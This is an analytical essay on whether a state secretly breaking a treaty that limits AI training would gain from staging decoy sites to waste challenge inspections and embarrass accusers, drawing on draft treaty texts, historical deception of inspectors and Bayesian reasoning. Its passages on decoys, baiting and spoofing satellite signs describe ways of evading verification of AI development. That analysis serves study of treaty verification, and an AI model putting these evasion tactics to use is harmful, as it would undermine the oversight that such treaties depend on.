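# Would staged suspicious activity backfire on a state violating an AI treaty?

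## What is staged suspicious activity, and what would count as backfiring?

Arms control treaties usually include verification procedures, which let each party check that the others are complying. Researchers have proposed treaties of this kind for artificial intelligence, mostly to halt or limit the training of very powerful systems. A state that secretly broke such a treaty would have to hide its violation. It might also stage suspicious activity, which means making harmless activity somewhere else look like a violation. Inspectors who follow the false signs lose time, and the government that raised the alarm may be embarrassed. It is an open question whether the violating state would benefit overall.

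Suppose two states, Norland and Estmark, belong with many others to a treaty that bans AI training above a set size and requires every party to declare its large data centres. Norland is running several thousand AI chips at an undeclared site, where it needs about a year to finish a forbidden training run. In the fourth month, Norland's security service stages suspicious activity at a disused factory in another province. Satellite analysts in Estmark notice the factory and judge that it might be an undeclared data centre. Estmark, now the accuser, takes its evidence to the treaty's governing body and asks for a challenge inspection, which is a short-notice visit to a suspected site at another party's request. The governing body agrees, and inspectors spend two days in the factory and find no AI chips.

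Norland's foreign minister then calls the visit harassment and asks for an apology. Estmark's government suspects a trick but cannot prove one, because an empty factory looks much the same whether somebody set it up or the analysts made a mistake. Two allies back Estmark, but most of the other parties would rather not take sides. Five months later Estmark asks for a second inspection. This time its analysts have the right address, but the governing body wants better evidence than before. By the time Estmark has supplied it, the training run is over and Norland has moved the chips.

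The factory served Norland as both a decoy and bait. A decoy is a site or signal that resembles a forbidden one and draws attention away from the real one, and this one used up a visit and some weeks of analysts' work. Baiting means provoking an accusation or inspection that the state knows will find nothing, in order to discredit the accuser. The baiting slowed down the second request. Either can work without the other. A decoy works as long as inspectors are looking in the wrong place, even if nobody is embarrassed. Baiting requires the inspectors to come and find nothing, preferably publicly, and a state with no violation to protect could try it just to weaken a rival's standing.

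For the first three months, Norland used plain hiding. It kept the real site out of sight and created no false signs. From the fourth month on, it had another secret to keep, and most of the disagreement about the tactic begins with that second secret.

### How the parties would check an AI treaty

Most proposals for verification start from the fact that training a leading AI system takes thousands of specialised chips running for months. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks. The parties have to confirm that the computing they have declared to one another is what they say it is, and that nobody is running large amounts of undeclared computing.

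The tools for checking declared data centres are mostly technical. Chips could keep protected logs of their work, network devices could intercept data passing between chips, and power meters could show whether the reported work accounts for the electricity used. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get round these hardware methods until much more research has been done.

Staged activity like Norland's targets the other half, the search for undeclared sites. For that search, the parties would rely heavily on national technical means, which are a state's own monitoring tools, such as satellites and signals intelligence. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates satellite detection of new data centres, chip factories and power infrastructure as highly feasible within a year. It also warns that satellite images are unlikely to distinguish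 AI data centres from other data centres, and that it may be hard even to tell a data centre from another industrial building. Heat images can help show whether a data centre is in use. In many cases, though, overhead images will only raise a suspicion, and inspectors will have to visit the site. A wasted visit matters because visits are scarce.

People are the other main source. Engineers, guards and suppliers may report what they have seen, and inspectors may interview staff. Baker and colleagues say that whistleblower programmes are among the methods that need the least preparation, but that their effectiveness depends on how many accomplices a violation needs and how loyal those accomplices are.

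*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts these methods into treaty language. It presents a model agreement written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose researchers regard superintelligent AI as a threat to human survival. The agreement, or MIRI draft, is meant to stop anyone from building such a system until it can be done safely, which might take decades. Its first governing members, the United States and China, form an Executive Council that decides by consensus. Under the council, a Coalition Technical Body led by a director-general receives the parties' declarations, coordinates monitoring and proposes changes to the technical rules. The two countries also keep separate verification efforts of their own, and the technical body must share everything it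 learns with them.

The MIRI draft bans training runs that use more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need approval and monitoring. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be in a declared facility. Parties list these clusters in a register, update it at least every 90 days, and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. The coalition would look for unregistered clusters by combining supply-chain records, power consumption data, intelligence, challenge inspections and reports from whistleblowers. The parties would offer whistleblowers asylum.

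Scher and colleagues estimate that a run of 10²² operations takes around a week on 16 H100s. A run a hundred times larger, at the threshold of the ban, would take about two years on the same cluster, which is the largest that a party may keep unmonitored. A state that wanted to finish sooner would need many more chips working together, which registers, satellites and informants might detect.

### Talks, but no treaty

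None of this is in force. Scher and colleagues say that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist, and by early December 2026 the United States and China had only a much more limited arrangement. On September 20 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed that the two governments notify each other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. He presented this as a communication channel, not as anything like a treaty, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington later that week. The summit ended without a formal AI agreement, according to Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) in *Before the first AI crisis*. But both governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and said they would set up the incident channel, as *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation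 On AI* (2026) reported.

Two months later, in mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* noted that public statements still did not say who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). When Udinmwen (2026) wrote about the agreement on November 28 in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither side had explained how it would work. The leaders planned to meet again in Miami in mid-December. Nothing announced so far would let one country's inspectors into another's data centres.

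No state has yet had AI treaty inspectors to deceive, and a limited search of research from 2025 and 2026 found no direct study of staged suspicious activity. Verification research has focused more on cheating. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that a cheater could falsify a chip's reported location, and Baker and colleagues want tests that catch code and data designed to defeat a re-run of a training job. Both concern forbidden activity made to look innocent, whereas staging makes innocent activity look forbidden. The evidence therefore has to come from draft treaty texts, the law of older arms control agreements, past cases in which states deceived inspectors, and theory. Drafts can show what a treaty might prohibit, but only the past cases show how governments behaved, and those disputes were about other weapons.

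### Worse off than what?

Here, a tactic backfires if it leaves the violating state worse off than if it had hidden its violation and staged nothing. Suppose Estmark eventually proves everything and the other parties cut off Norland's chip imports for ten years. Norland is now worse off than if it had kept the treaty, which is a good argument against cheating. But the factory backfired only if Norland would have been better off hiding its violation without it.

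Whether the staging at the factory backfired depends on what would have happened if Norland had kept the same hidden site but staged nothing. If inspectors would have found the site in the sixth month, before the run was finished, then the staging let Norland finish training its model and may have left it better off despite the punishment. If they would never have found the site, and the odd activity at the factory made Estmark's analysts look harder at Norland, then the staging backfired, even if nobody ever worked out that the factory was a set-up. A reasonable decision can also turn out badly through bad luck, so a government deciding whether to stage anything would want to know how staging and not staging compare on average, given what it can foresee.

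For a state to be penalized for the staging itself, several things have to happen in turn. First, the other parties have to discover that the signs were false. In the invented case, the inspection reveals most of this within two days, and Norland accepts that because baiting depends on an empty site. Attribution is harder, because the parties have to establish who caused the anomaly and whether it was deliberate. An empty factory fits a plot by Norland's security service about as well as it fits a firm's abandoned project, a mistake by Estmark's analysts or an attempt by a third state to frame Norland. Enough of the accusers then have to agree on what happened to start the treaty's procedures. Finally, their response has to harm Norland in some way that the hidden site alone would not have led to.

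If each of these four steps had a 70 percent chance of happening once the earlier ones had, all four would happen about 24 percent of the time (0.7⁴ ≈ 0.24). The 70 percent is made up, but it shows how an argument can be weak overall even when each step is likely. This calculation has two limits. First, one good piece of evidence can establish several steps at once. A defector with the security service's written orders, for example, would settle attribution and probably most of the dispute among the accusers. Second, Estmark can point more of its own satellites at Norland without anyone's agreement, so part of the response can happen even if one of the steps fails.

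The argument that staging would backfire is mainly about intent. Unlike many false alarms, a factory set up by a government to fool inspectors has no innocent explanation, and once the other parties learn of it they will ask what it was meant to protect. Staging might also break the treaty itself. Arms control agreements often require parties to help inspectors and clear up doubts about compliance, and the MIRI draft prohibits deliberate concealment that impedes verification. Baker and colleagues observe that refusing to cooperate with verification could be presumed to indicate a real violation, as in nuclear non-proliferation, and other governments might well interpret a staged site the same way. The state would then face tighter inspection while it had a real violation to hide. Staging also requires staff, which increases the number of people who might reveal the deception.

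Those who think the state would get away with it look instead at what the accusers could prove. Nothing forbidden happened at the factory. Norland keeps plausible deniability, meaning that it can deny responsibility and nobody can show the denial is false. Estmark's best evidence may be secret intelligence, which Baker and colleagues describe as harder for third parties to verify. Governments that trade with Norland have reasons to accept its story. Under the MIRI draft, a challenge inspection needs the consensus of the Executive Council, so a single doubtful member could block the next one, and an accuser who has been wrong in public should expect doubts. Norland does not have to convince anyone that it is innocent, because its training run needs a year and the dispute over the empty factory could easily last that long.

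## What happened to states that misled inspectors in the past?

Historians have closely studied three cases in which governments deceived foreign inspectors or intelligence analysts: Iraq between 1991 and 2003, Libya in 1990 and Israel in the 1960s. In a fourth case, American experts visited a tunnel in North Korea in 1999 and found it empty, although it is doubtful that anyone had tricked them into going there. The outcomes range from invasion to no visible penalty, so both sides of the argument can cite a precedent. The value of each precedent depends on what the government faked or left unclear, who saw through it and how soon, whether the accusers agreed, and what consequences the government faced.

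### Iraq, 1991 to 2003

Iraq looks like the clearest case of deception ending badly. After a US-led coalition drove Iraq's army out of Kuwait in early 1991, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes and its longer-range missiles. Severe trade sanctions would stay in place until inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and a new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), confirmed that it had done so.

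Saddam Hussein's government chose to admit only what it thought the inspectors already knew. Hussein Kamil, Saddam's son-in-law and the head of the weapons programmes, told the scientist preparing the nuclear declaration to leave out everything else. Reid Pauly reconstructs this decision in *Sanctions with Inspectors*, a chapter of *The Art of Coercion* (2025), drawing on Iraqi records captured in 2003. During 1991 Iraq secretly destroyed most of what it had not declared, along with the records that could have proved the destruction, so it could no longer show that it had largely disarmed.

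The most elaborate cover-up was at Rashdiya, where Iraq had developed centrifuges for enriching uranium. Mahdi Obeidi, who ran the centrifuge research, had the building stripped to its frame and the topsoil carted away. Workers then put up an exact copy with no detectable trace of enriched uranium. Iraq's staging had the opposite purpose to Norland's, since it was meant to hide evidence of a real violation.

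By the middle of 1991, UNSCOM's inspectors had concluded that Iraq's declaration was incomplete. That September, Iraqi officials tried to stop a team from leaving a site with papers on the nuclear weapons programme, which led to a standoff in a car park. Iraq admitted to planning a centrifuge plant when inspectors produced evidence of it. When they asked for better answers about Al-Atheer, where Iraqi scientists had worked on turning nuclear material into a weapon, Saddam let them demolish eight buildings rather than explain their purpose. American officials called this pattern "cheat and retreat". They realised only after invading Iraq that the weapons had gone.

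In August 1995 Hussein Kamil fled to Jordan and told the UN about a biological weapons programme that had produced missile warheads, and about a rushed attempt to build a nuclear bomb before the Gulf War. Officials in Baghdad assumed he would reveal everything, so they boxed up their remaining documents and locked them in a henhouse on a farm Kamil owned. A security officer then hinted to the inspectors that they should look there. The documents were real, but officials had staged the scene to blame Kamil for years of official concealment. The CIA later judged that Iraq had been trying to come clean while saving face, and that its major concealment operations ended that year.

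At the time, Western analysts concluded that if Iraq had hidden so much for four years, it could be hiding more. In a 2006 review of its own mistakes, extracts of which were published in Time magazine, the CIA admitted that Iraq's clumsy but genuine moves towards openness had seemed to confirm that it was still concealing weapons. The agency also said that once analysts know a government is good at deceiving them, this heavily influences everything they later conclude about it.

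The same thing happened in February 2003, when Secretary of State Colin Powell played the Security Council intercepted messages in which Iraqi officials ordered a site cleaned before inspectors arrived. Powell presented this as a cover-up of active programmes. Iraqi records show that the officials were worried about residue from a programme that had ended long before (Helfont, 2023, *The Iraq War's Intelligence Failures Are Still Misunderstood*).

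#### Was Saddam bluffing?

One popular explanation of Saddam's behavior would make Iraq the closest precedent for staged suspicion. According to this explanation, he deliberately left it unclear whether he had disarmed because he wanted Iran to believe that he still had the weapons. An Iraqi general called this "deterrence by doubt". The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the invasion, gave this view official backing in 2004. *Regime Strategic Intent*, a part of the group's final report, said that Saddam's need to bluff made it too dangerous for him to reveal clearly that he had disarmed. Saddam told the FBI after his capture that he had lied about his weapons to keep Iran uncertain, according to an interview published by the National Security Archive (2013), a research institute in Washington.

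The evidence that Saddam was bluffing is weaker than it sounds. The Survey Group's analysts acknowledged that many of their witnesses were prisoners who feared prosecution, and one of Saddam's closest advisers told them that Saddam had never discussed deception as a policy. According to Helfont, scholars have found no sign of the strategy in millions of pages of internal records, and the general who coined the phrase later retracted it. Iraq had also spent a decade telling the world that it had no such weapons, which is hard to reconcile with a bluff. In a private meeting in 1998, Saddam told his advisers, "We have nothing; not even one screw." Pauly found no new evidence for the bluff either.

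Two other explanations fit the records better. The political scientist Gregory Koblentz, whose argument Helfont summarises, points to the Special Security Organization, which protected Saddam against coups. In 1991 Saddam had also put it in charge of hiding weapons. When UNSCOM later investigated how the weapons had been hidden, its inspectors asked to look inside this agency. Saddam had reason to refuse, because the United States had already attempted a coup and its intelligence services had penetrated the inspection teams. Analysts in Washington took the refusal to mean that he was still hiding weapons.

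*Cheater's Dilemma* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2020) traces Iraq's trouble with inspectors to its incentives and its bureaucracy. Further admissions made it less likely that sanctions would end, but continued denial also kept them in place. Saddam's subordinates made this worse because they feared that disclosing information would anger him, even when they had permission to do so.

Pauly accepts this but thinks it puts too much blame on Iraqi mismanagement, because the accusers had given Iraq little reason to expect sanctions relief. In March 1997 Secretary of State Madeleine Albright rejected the view that sanctions should end if Iraq met its disarmament obligations. In 1998 Congress made overthrowing Saddam's government official American policy. Saddam told his advisers that they could have sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without them, and he stopped cooperating that year.

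If Koblentz and Braut-Hegghammer are right, Iraq was not staging suspicious activity. The doubts were left over from earlier concealment, which had mostly ended, and Iraq could not dispel them. The case is therefore little evidence of whether a decoy works. It does support one part of the argument for backfire, that a government with a record of deception may no longer be able to reassure anyone, even when it tells the truth. Norland would presumably have the same problem if its staging were exposed. Unlike Iraq by then, it would also have a real violation for suspicious inspectors to find.

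#### What the deception cost Iraq

Iraq's accusers were split over sanctions. France and Russia wanted to relax them step by step as Iraq complied, while the United States and Britain insisted on complete disarmament first. In October 1994 Saddam tried to exploit the split by moving troops towards Kuwait, hoping that France, Russia and China would help turn the crisis into an end to sanctions. He was manufacturing an alarm to divide his accusers, though he did it by openly threatening a neighbour rather than by staging suspicious activity. The attempt failed because Washington held the coalition together, and Saddam withdrew his troops. The split helped him more over a longer period, and the Survey Group's analysts judged that by the end of 1999 Iraq was close to escaping the sanctions in practice.

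By Pauly's figures, Iraq's economy shrank from $180 billion in 1990 to $20 billion in 1998. In March 2003 the United States invaded and removed the government. It is hard to say how much of this resulted from Iraq's deception of inspectors, because the sanctions began as a response to Iraq's invasion of Kuwait and war damage caused part of the economic collapse.

Historians also disagree about why the invasion happened. Stieb (2023), in *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?*, sorts them into a security school, which stresses fear of Iraqi weapons and of links to terrorists, and a hegemony school, which holds that Washington was trying to preserve and extend its dominance. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro take the security view on the international relations blog Duck of Minerva, arguing that the main aim was to stop a suspected nuclear programme before it shifted the balance of power. If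 they are right, the doubts Iraq created in 1991 helped bring down its government.

The timing partly supports the other school of thought. In July 2002, the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service reported that Washington now saw military action as inevitable, according to British minutes reproduced by the National Security Archive. Inspectors did not return to Iraq until that November. Pauly concludes that nothing Saddam did at that stage could have prevented the invasion.

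The Iraq war also harmed the countries that made the accusations. It killed 4,486 American troops, 318 allied troops and a far larger number of Iraqis, whom Time did not try to count. The search for weapons found no active programme. This embarrassed Washington in the way baiting is meant to, but by then the United States had already removed the Iraqi government, which could have benefited from the embarrassment.

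### The fire at Rabta

Libya is a much clearer test of whether outsiders can recognise a staged scene. By the late 1980s American officials were convinced that a factory at Rabta, in the desert south-west of Tripoli, was a poison gas plant. Muammar Gaddafi, Libya's leader, said it made medicines. No treaty yet banned the production of chemical weapons, and no inspectors were due to visit. Libya instead faced the threat of an air raid. American aircraft had bombed Tripoli and Benghazi in 1986, and in December 1988 President Reagan said he was considering using force against the plant.

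On 14 March 1990 Libya reported that the plant at Rabta had burned. Its ambassador to Italy said that a worker had started the fire and would be executed, while his government blamed the United States, Israel and West Germany. US officials at first believed that the plant was damaged. The White House spokesman, Marlin Fitzwater, declared it "out of business", according to an Associated Press report in the Roanoke Times (1990). *Libya and the Quest for Chemical Weapons* (Terrill, 1994) recounts that officials estimated it could not operate for at least a year.

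About a week after the fire, the French company Spot Image, which sold commercial satellite pictures, said that the main buildings seemed untouched. The black marks were on storage buildings some 800 yards away. By 30 March an unnamed source in Washington was telling the Associated Press that the damage was far less than officials had first thought. In April the president of Spot Image said that the black areas were mostly paint. There were also reports that large numbers of old tyres had gone to the site, presumably to make smoke. *Libya Chemical Facilities*, a history by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, mentions convoys of trucks leaving just before the fire and an unexpected holiday for the workers. On 18 June Fitzwater said that the fire now seemed most likely to have been a hoax.

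The first doubts emerged after about a week, and an official verdict took three months. Attribution was easier than in most such cases. Anti-aircraft weapons protected the plant and Libya controlled the ground, so few people apart from the Libyan authorities could have painted scorch marks on its buildings. Even so, Fitzwater said only "most likely", and Terrill allows that the Libyans might have exaggerated a small real fire. An empty factory would be harder for an accuser to deal with, because there would be no scorch marks to examine and nobody would need to have faked anything.

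By 1990, before the fire, the main accusers, the United States and West Germany, already agreed that Rabta was a working weapons factory. West Germany had been slow to accept the American view of the plant, which a West German company, Imhausen-Chemie, had helped build. Western governments later rejected Libya's claim that it had cleaned up the site and converted it to making medicines.

Neither Terrill nor NTI describes any penalty for the hoax itself. NTI reports that exposure severely hampered the plant's operations in 1991 and led Gaddafi to start a new underground complex at Tarhunah. But that harm came from the plant's exposure as a weapons factory, which the United States had publicised in 1988, well before the fake fire. The fire made Libya look ridiculous but added little to what its accusers already believed.

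Keeping up the pretence may also have delayed Libya's own work at Rabta, which Terrill suggests it slowed or stopped so that the damage would seem real. Gaddafi announced the plant's reopening only after the Gulf War. It is impossible to know whether the fire helped prevent an attack. An Italian official at the time thought that was its purpose, and the United States never bombed the plant. Libya gave up chemical weapons in 2003 and then disclosed more than 20 tonnes of mustard gas.

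The Rabta fire was meant to make analysts lose interest in a site, whereas a decoy has to attract their interest and hold it while something else goes on elsewhere. Rabta therefore shows how quickly good pictures can expose a crude fake, but not whether a fake can waste inspectors' time.

### Dimona and its American visitors

Israel's deception was more ambitious than Libya's and lasted much longer. Under a secret 1957 agreement, France helped Israel build a nuclear complex near Dimona, in the Negev desert. Its six underground storeys housed a separation plant, which extracts plutonium for weapons from used reactor fuel. American intelligence discovered the complex in late 1960, and Prime Minister David Ben-Gurion told the Israeli parliament that it was a research reactor for peaceful purposes.

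President Kennedy pressed Israel to let American scientists visit its nuclear reactor. In *How Israel Deceived the U.S. and Built the Bomb*, Cohen and Burr (2025) count eight visits between 1961 and 1969, although they mention nine teams in an earlier article. Israel broke assurances that its leaders had given to American presidents, but it did not break a treaty. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did not yet exist when the visits began, and Israel has never joined it.

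The staff at Dimona spent weeks preparing for each visit. They hid the underground separation plant and disguised other parts of the site. The director, Manes Pratt, told inspectors that Israel was training its scientists for a future of nuclear power. In January 1965 the inspectors learned that the centre had no approved budget for the coming year and that some of its institutes would soon be idle. *How Israel Built a Nuclear Program Right Under the Americans' Noses* (Cohen and Burr, 2021) explains that this slowdown was real, but Israel used it to support the cover story. The first team reported in 1961 that nothing had been concealed from it, and no later team found the separation plant.

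The most famous detail of the deception, a fake control room, is plausible but unproven. In *The Samson Option* (1991), the journalist Seymour Hersh wrote that the Israelis showed their visitors a fake control room that gave a misleading picture of how the reactor was running. Cohen and Burr note that this account rests on anonymous Israeli sources, and none of the American documents they describe confirms it. That is weak evidence against it, because scientists fooled by a fake control room would have had no reason to report one. The documents do show that Israel told its visitors a false story about the site and that the visitors believed it, so the case for a large deception does not depend on the control room.

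Israel also controlled the terms of the visits. Before the 1965 trip, the State Department asked for two full days on site, access to operating records and the right to take independent measurements. Prime Minister Levi Eshkol refused and said the Americans must come as invited guests, not inspectors. The team got ten hours on a Saturday. Its hosts ended the tour in the late afternoon, before the team had been inside every building, and ruled questions about uranium purchases abroad outside the scope of the visit. Washington did not use its considerable leverage over Israel.

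What happened next comes closer to Norland's plan than anything else in these cases. American analysts had warned that two years without a visit would be highly dangerous, because Israel could use the time to build a separation plant, which they wrongly assumed it had not started. The reassuring findings of January 1965 helped persuade the State Department that the next visit could wait until after Israel's election in November. Israel finished the plant around this time, and by 1966 it was producing plutonium for weapons. Norland would hope that an empty factory would similarly make its accuser less insistent on another inspection, although the Americans relaxed because they felt reassured and not because anyone had embarrassed them.

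Some American officials did see through the story. A joint committee of intelligence agencies reported as early as December 1960 that the project included a separation plant. Later estimates treated the plant as something Israel had not yet decided to build, and Cohen and Burr cannot explain why the finding disappeared. In March 1967 the State Department's intelligence bureau relayed a report from sources in Tel Aviv that Israel had finished, or nearly finished, a separation plant at Dimona and could assemble a weapon within six to eight weeks. The scientists who visited that April reported flatly that no such plant existed, and nobody knows whether they had heard about the March report. About a month later, in the crisis before the Six-Day War, Israel assembled its first two or three nuclear devices.

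The site was fully exposed to the public only in 1986, when the whistleblower Mordechai Vanunu described it to the *Sunday Times* and Francis Perrin, a former head of France's atomic energy programme, confirmed that France had supplied the underground plant. By then, American intelligence had believed for years that Israel had the bomb. President Nixon and Prime Minister Golda Meir had reached a secret understanding in September 1969, and no American president since has publicly acknowledged the weapons or pressed Israel to join the treaty. Cohen and Burr report no punishment for deceiving the inspectors.

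Israel may have escaped punishment because the truth came out only after the weapons existed, when Washington had less to gain from a confrontation. It may also have escaped because Washington was friendly and wanted other things from the relationship. Cohen and Burr say that Johnson and his advisers often had to balance non-proliferation against other political and security concerns. Both explanations are probably true, but one case isn't enough to tell how much each mattered.

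### The empty tunnel at Kumchang-ri

North Korea is the only one of the four states where inspectors followed up a prominent accusation and found nothing. In 1994 it signed the Agreed Framework, under which it froze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and two power reactors. Four years later, allegations spread in Washington that an underground construction site at Kumchang-ri was part of a secret nuclear weapons programme. After North Korea also fired a three-stage rocket over Japan, Congress threatened to stop funding the agreement.

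North Korea at first demanded $300 million to let Americans see the site. It dropped the demand in March 1999 after months of talks, and the United States offered a pilot project to help it grow potatoes. Fourteen American scientists and weapons specialists inspected the site from 18 to 24 May. The State Department's spokesman, James Rubin, said they had found "an extensive, empty tunnel complex" and that there was no basis so far to conclude that North Korea had broken the agreement. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Says N. Korea Site Nuclear Free; Perry Visits Pyongyang* (1999) reports these details.

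There is no good evidence that North Korea staged the activity at Kumchang-ri, though the episode could pass for successful baiting. The Arms Control Association's account mentions no planted information or false signals. Rubin said construction had not reached the stage at which anyone would expect to find nuclear equipment. Sceptics suspected that North Korea had moved equipment out, because satellites had seen more vehicles and people at the site before the inspection. If they were right, North Korea was hiding a real violation rather than staging a decoy. Its demand for $300 million shows that it was willing to profit from the suspicion, but not that it created the suspicion.

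It is also unclear how much North Korea gained. The United States announced 400,000 tons of food aid that May, which brought the year's total to 600,000 tons. But it had given 500,000 tons in 1998, and officials insisted that the aid was purely humanitarian. The day after the inspection ended, the presidential envoy William Perry arrived in Pyongyang with the most senior American delegation that had ever visited. But North Korea had agreed to let the Americans return to the empty tunnel the following year, and every year after that if they asked.

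The visit did not embarrass the American government much either. President Clinton's administration wanted to save the Agreed Framework, and the empty tunnel helped it meet the conditions Congress had set for $35 million of funding. Critics in Washington doubted the result. The officials who sent the inspectors in 1999 were probably relieved by it, whereas arguments for baiting tend to rely on the assumption that the accuser wants to find a violation and loses face when it does not.

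### Comparing the cases

| Case | What the government faked or left unclear | Who saw through it, and when | Did the accusers agree? | What it cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1991–2003 | Secretly destroyed weapons and kept no proof | Inspectors saw within months that the declaration was incomplete; Western agencies learned only after the invasion that the weapons had gone | No; the Security Council split over sanctions | Prolonged sanctions, then invasion; historians dispute how much the deception contributed |
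| Libya, 1990 | Simulated heavy fire damage at a weapons plant | Satellite analysts, in about a week | Mostly | No known penalty for the hoax |
| Israel, 1961–1969 | Disguised a weapons site as a research centre | A few American officials during the 1960s; the public in 1986 | No; American officials disagreed among themselves | No known American penalty |
| North Korea, 1999 | Possibly nothing | Inspectors found an empty tunnel after months of talks | No; the administration and its critics disagreed | No known penalty, but repeat visits |

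Each state's relationship with the United States, the chief accuser in all four cases, explains its punishment better than its deception does. Israel, a friend, ran the longest and most careful operation and suffered least. Iraq had already disarmed when it suffered the worst outcome, but American leaders had wanted Saddam gone for years. Hostility alone did not bring punishment, however. Libya's fake fire led to no attack, and North Korea received food and a presidential envoy. An accuser also considers the harm a confrontation could do it and what it still hopes to get from the other side. Norland's relations with Estmark might therefore be a better guide to how it would fare than the quality of its decoy.

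It is also hard to isolate the effect of the deception, because judging whether a tactic backfired requires comparing it with plain hiding. Only the Libyan case comes close to allowing that comparison. Libya's accusers had made up their minds about the plant before the fire and treated the plant much the same afterwards, so the hoax seems to have made little difference in either direction.

None of the four governments is known to have built decoys to use up inspectors' visits. Iraq had UN inspectors in the country for most of the 1990s and spent its effort keeping them away from real secrets. Most of these operations tried to make guilty sites look innocent. Making an innocent site look guilty would mean inviting attention, which might bring more satellite surveillance and interviews, and these cases give little evidence of what would happen then.

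The record is also incomplete, which could bias conclusions in either direction. It leaves out deceptions that nobody discovered, so exposure looks more common than it is. If Vanunu and Perrin had kept quiet, historians would know much less about Dimona, and there may be other sites where everyone did keep quiet. Some failed decoys are probably missing too, because an intelligence service that recognises a fake site may say nothing, to avoid revealing how it knew, and send its inspectors elsewhere.

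## What would an exposed decoy tell the other parties?

Suppose the inspectors had found that the cooling towers on the roof of Norland's disused factory had no pipes running to them. They might conclude that Norland was training a forbidden model somewhere else. To reach that conclusion, they would have to establish that the site was empty, that somebody had built it to attract attention, and that Norland was hiding a violation elsewhere.

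Inspectors can tell from a visit whether the factory is empty, but to show that someone meant it to attract attention, they need evidence of purpose, such as written orders or equipment with no other use. The hidden violation is somewhere they have not visited, so nothing in the factory can prove it directly. Proof of staging shows that Norland meant to deceive someone, which is bad faith in the everyday sense, if not necessarily the legal one. How strongly it suggests a hidden violation depends on how often states that are not cheating also stage decoys.

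The purpose of a fake data centre may be easier to prove than that of most buildings, because a decoy has to be conspicuous. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that satellites can reliably detect data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100 chips. The main clue is the cooling equipment. A data centre of that size can fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres, and only 3 percent of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. A data centre a tenth as large uses the same chillers as hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. Norland's decoy would therefore need either equipment that is hard to explain in an empty factory or another way to get noticed, such as a planted rumour.

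### Working out the odds

Bayes' rule is the standard method for calculating how much a piece of evidence should change a belief. The CIA analyst Jack Zlotnick, in *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, describes a research project in which the agency's analysts tried it out. They used the version that works with odds:

R = P × L

P is the odds before the evidence and R is the odds after it. L, the likelihood ratio, is the probability of the evidence if one explanation is true, divided by its probability if the other is true. In Zlotnick's example, a foreign army moves troops to a border. If an analyst thinks such a move is twice as likely when war is imminent as when it is not, L is 2 and the odds of war double.

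The numbers in this example are made up. Leaving the factory aside, Estmark's analysts think there is a 10 percent chance that Norland is cheating, so the odds are 1 to 9. The inspectors then report that the factory is empty.

A trusting analyst, who has never considered staging, thinks the factory was either a real hidden data centre or a mistake. If Norland is cheating, inspectors have a 50 percent chance of finding the factory empty. If Norland is complying, the chance is 90 percent rather than 100, because there is a small risk that they find machinery they cannot identify. The likelihood ratio L is therefore 50/90, or about 0.56. The odds that Norland is cheating fall to about 1 to 16, so the analyst's belief that it is cheating falls from 10 percent to about 6 percent.

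A wary analyst compares how likely the whole episode, from the suspicious signs to the inspectors finding an empty building, would be in a compliant state and in a cheating one. In a compliant state, it happens mostly by accident. A cheating state has the same accidental false alarms and may stage others. If the episode is twice as likely in a cheating state, the estimated chance that the state is cheating rises from 10 percent to about 18 percent (odds of 2 to 9).

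Correcting the trusting analyst's 50 percent would not be enough to reach the wary analyst's figure. Even if a cheating state's factory were certain to be empty, the ratio would be 100 to 90, and belief would rise to only 11 percent. Most of the difference comes from the wary analyst asking why there was an alarm at all.

Now suppose a defector brings out the security service's written orders for the factory. If proof of staging is 20 times as likely from a cheating state as from a compliant one, the odds that Norland is cheating become 20 to 9, a probability of about 69 percent. That is a large change, but it leaves almost one chance in three that Norland has no forbidden site.

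Finding an empty building can help or hurt the state that staged the suspicious activity there, depending on whether the accuser has considered that it might be staged. After reading the same inspection report, the trusting analyst trusted Norland more and the wary analyst trusted it less. The tactic should work best the first time, before anyone has seen it used.

The trusting analyst may also be too easily reassured. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that when a state is actively hiding its data centres, nobody can rule out secret facilities with the computing power of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. They estimate that about a million of the world's AI chips may be impossible to trace to an owner. Norland needs only several thousand, and it could have put them in many places besides the factory. An analyst who took this into account might put the chance of finding the factory empty, if Norland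 were cheating, at 85 percent instead of 50. The analyst's estimate of the probability that Norland is cheating would then fall only from 10 percent to 9.5.

The conclusion also depends heavily on what each government already believed. The table shows the resulting belief that Norland is cheating for three starting beliefs, again with invented numbers.

| Evidence, and how much likelier it is if Norland is cheating | Starting from 1% | Starting from 10% | Starting from 40% |
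|---|---|---|---|
| Empty site, staging not considered (0.56 times) | 0.6% | 6% | 27% |
| Empty site, staging considered (2 times) | 2% | 18% | 57% |
| Proof of staging, if compliant states sometimes stage too (5 times) | 5% | 36% | 77% |
| Proof of staging, if compliant states rarely do (20 times) | 17% | 69% | 93% |

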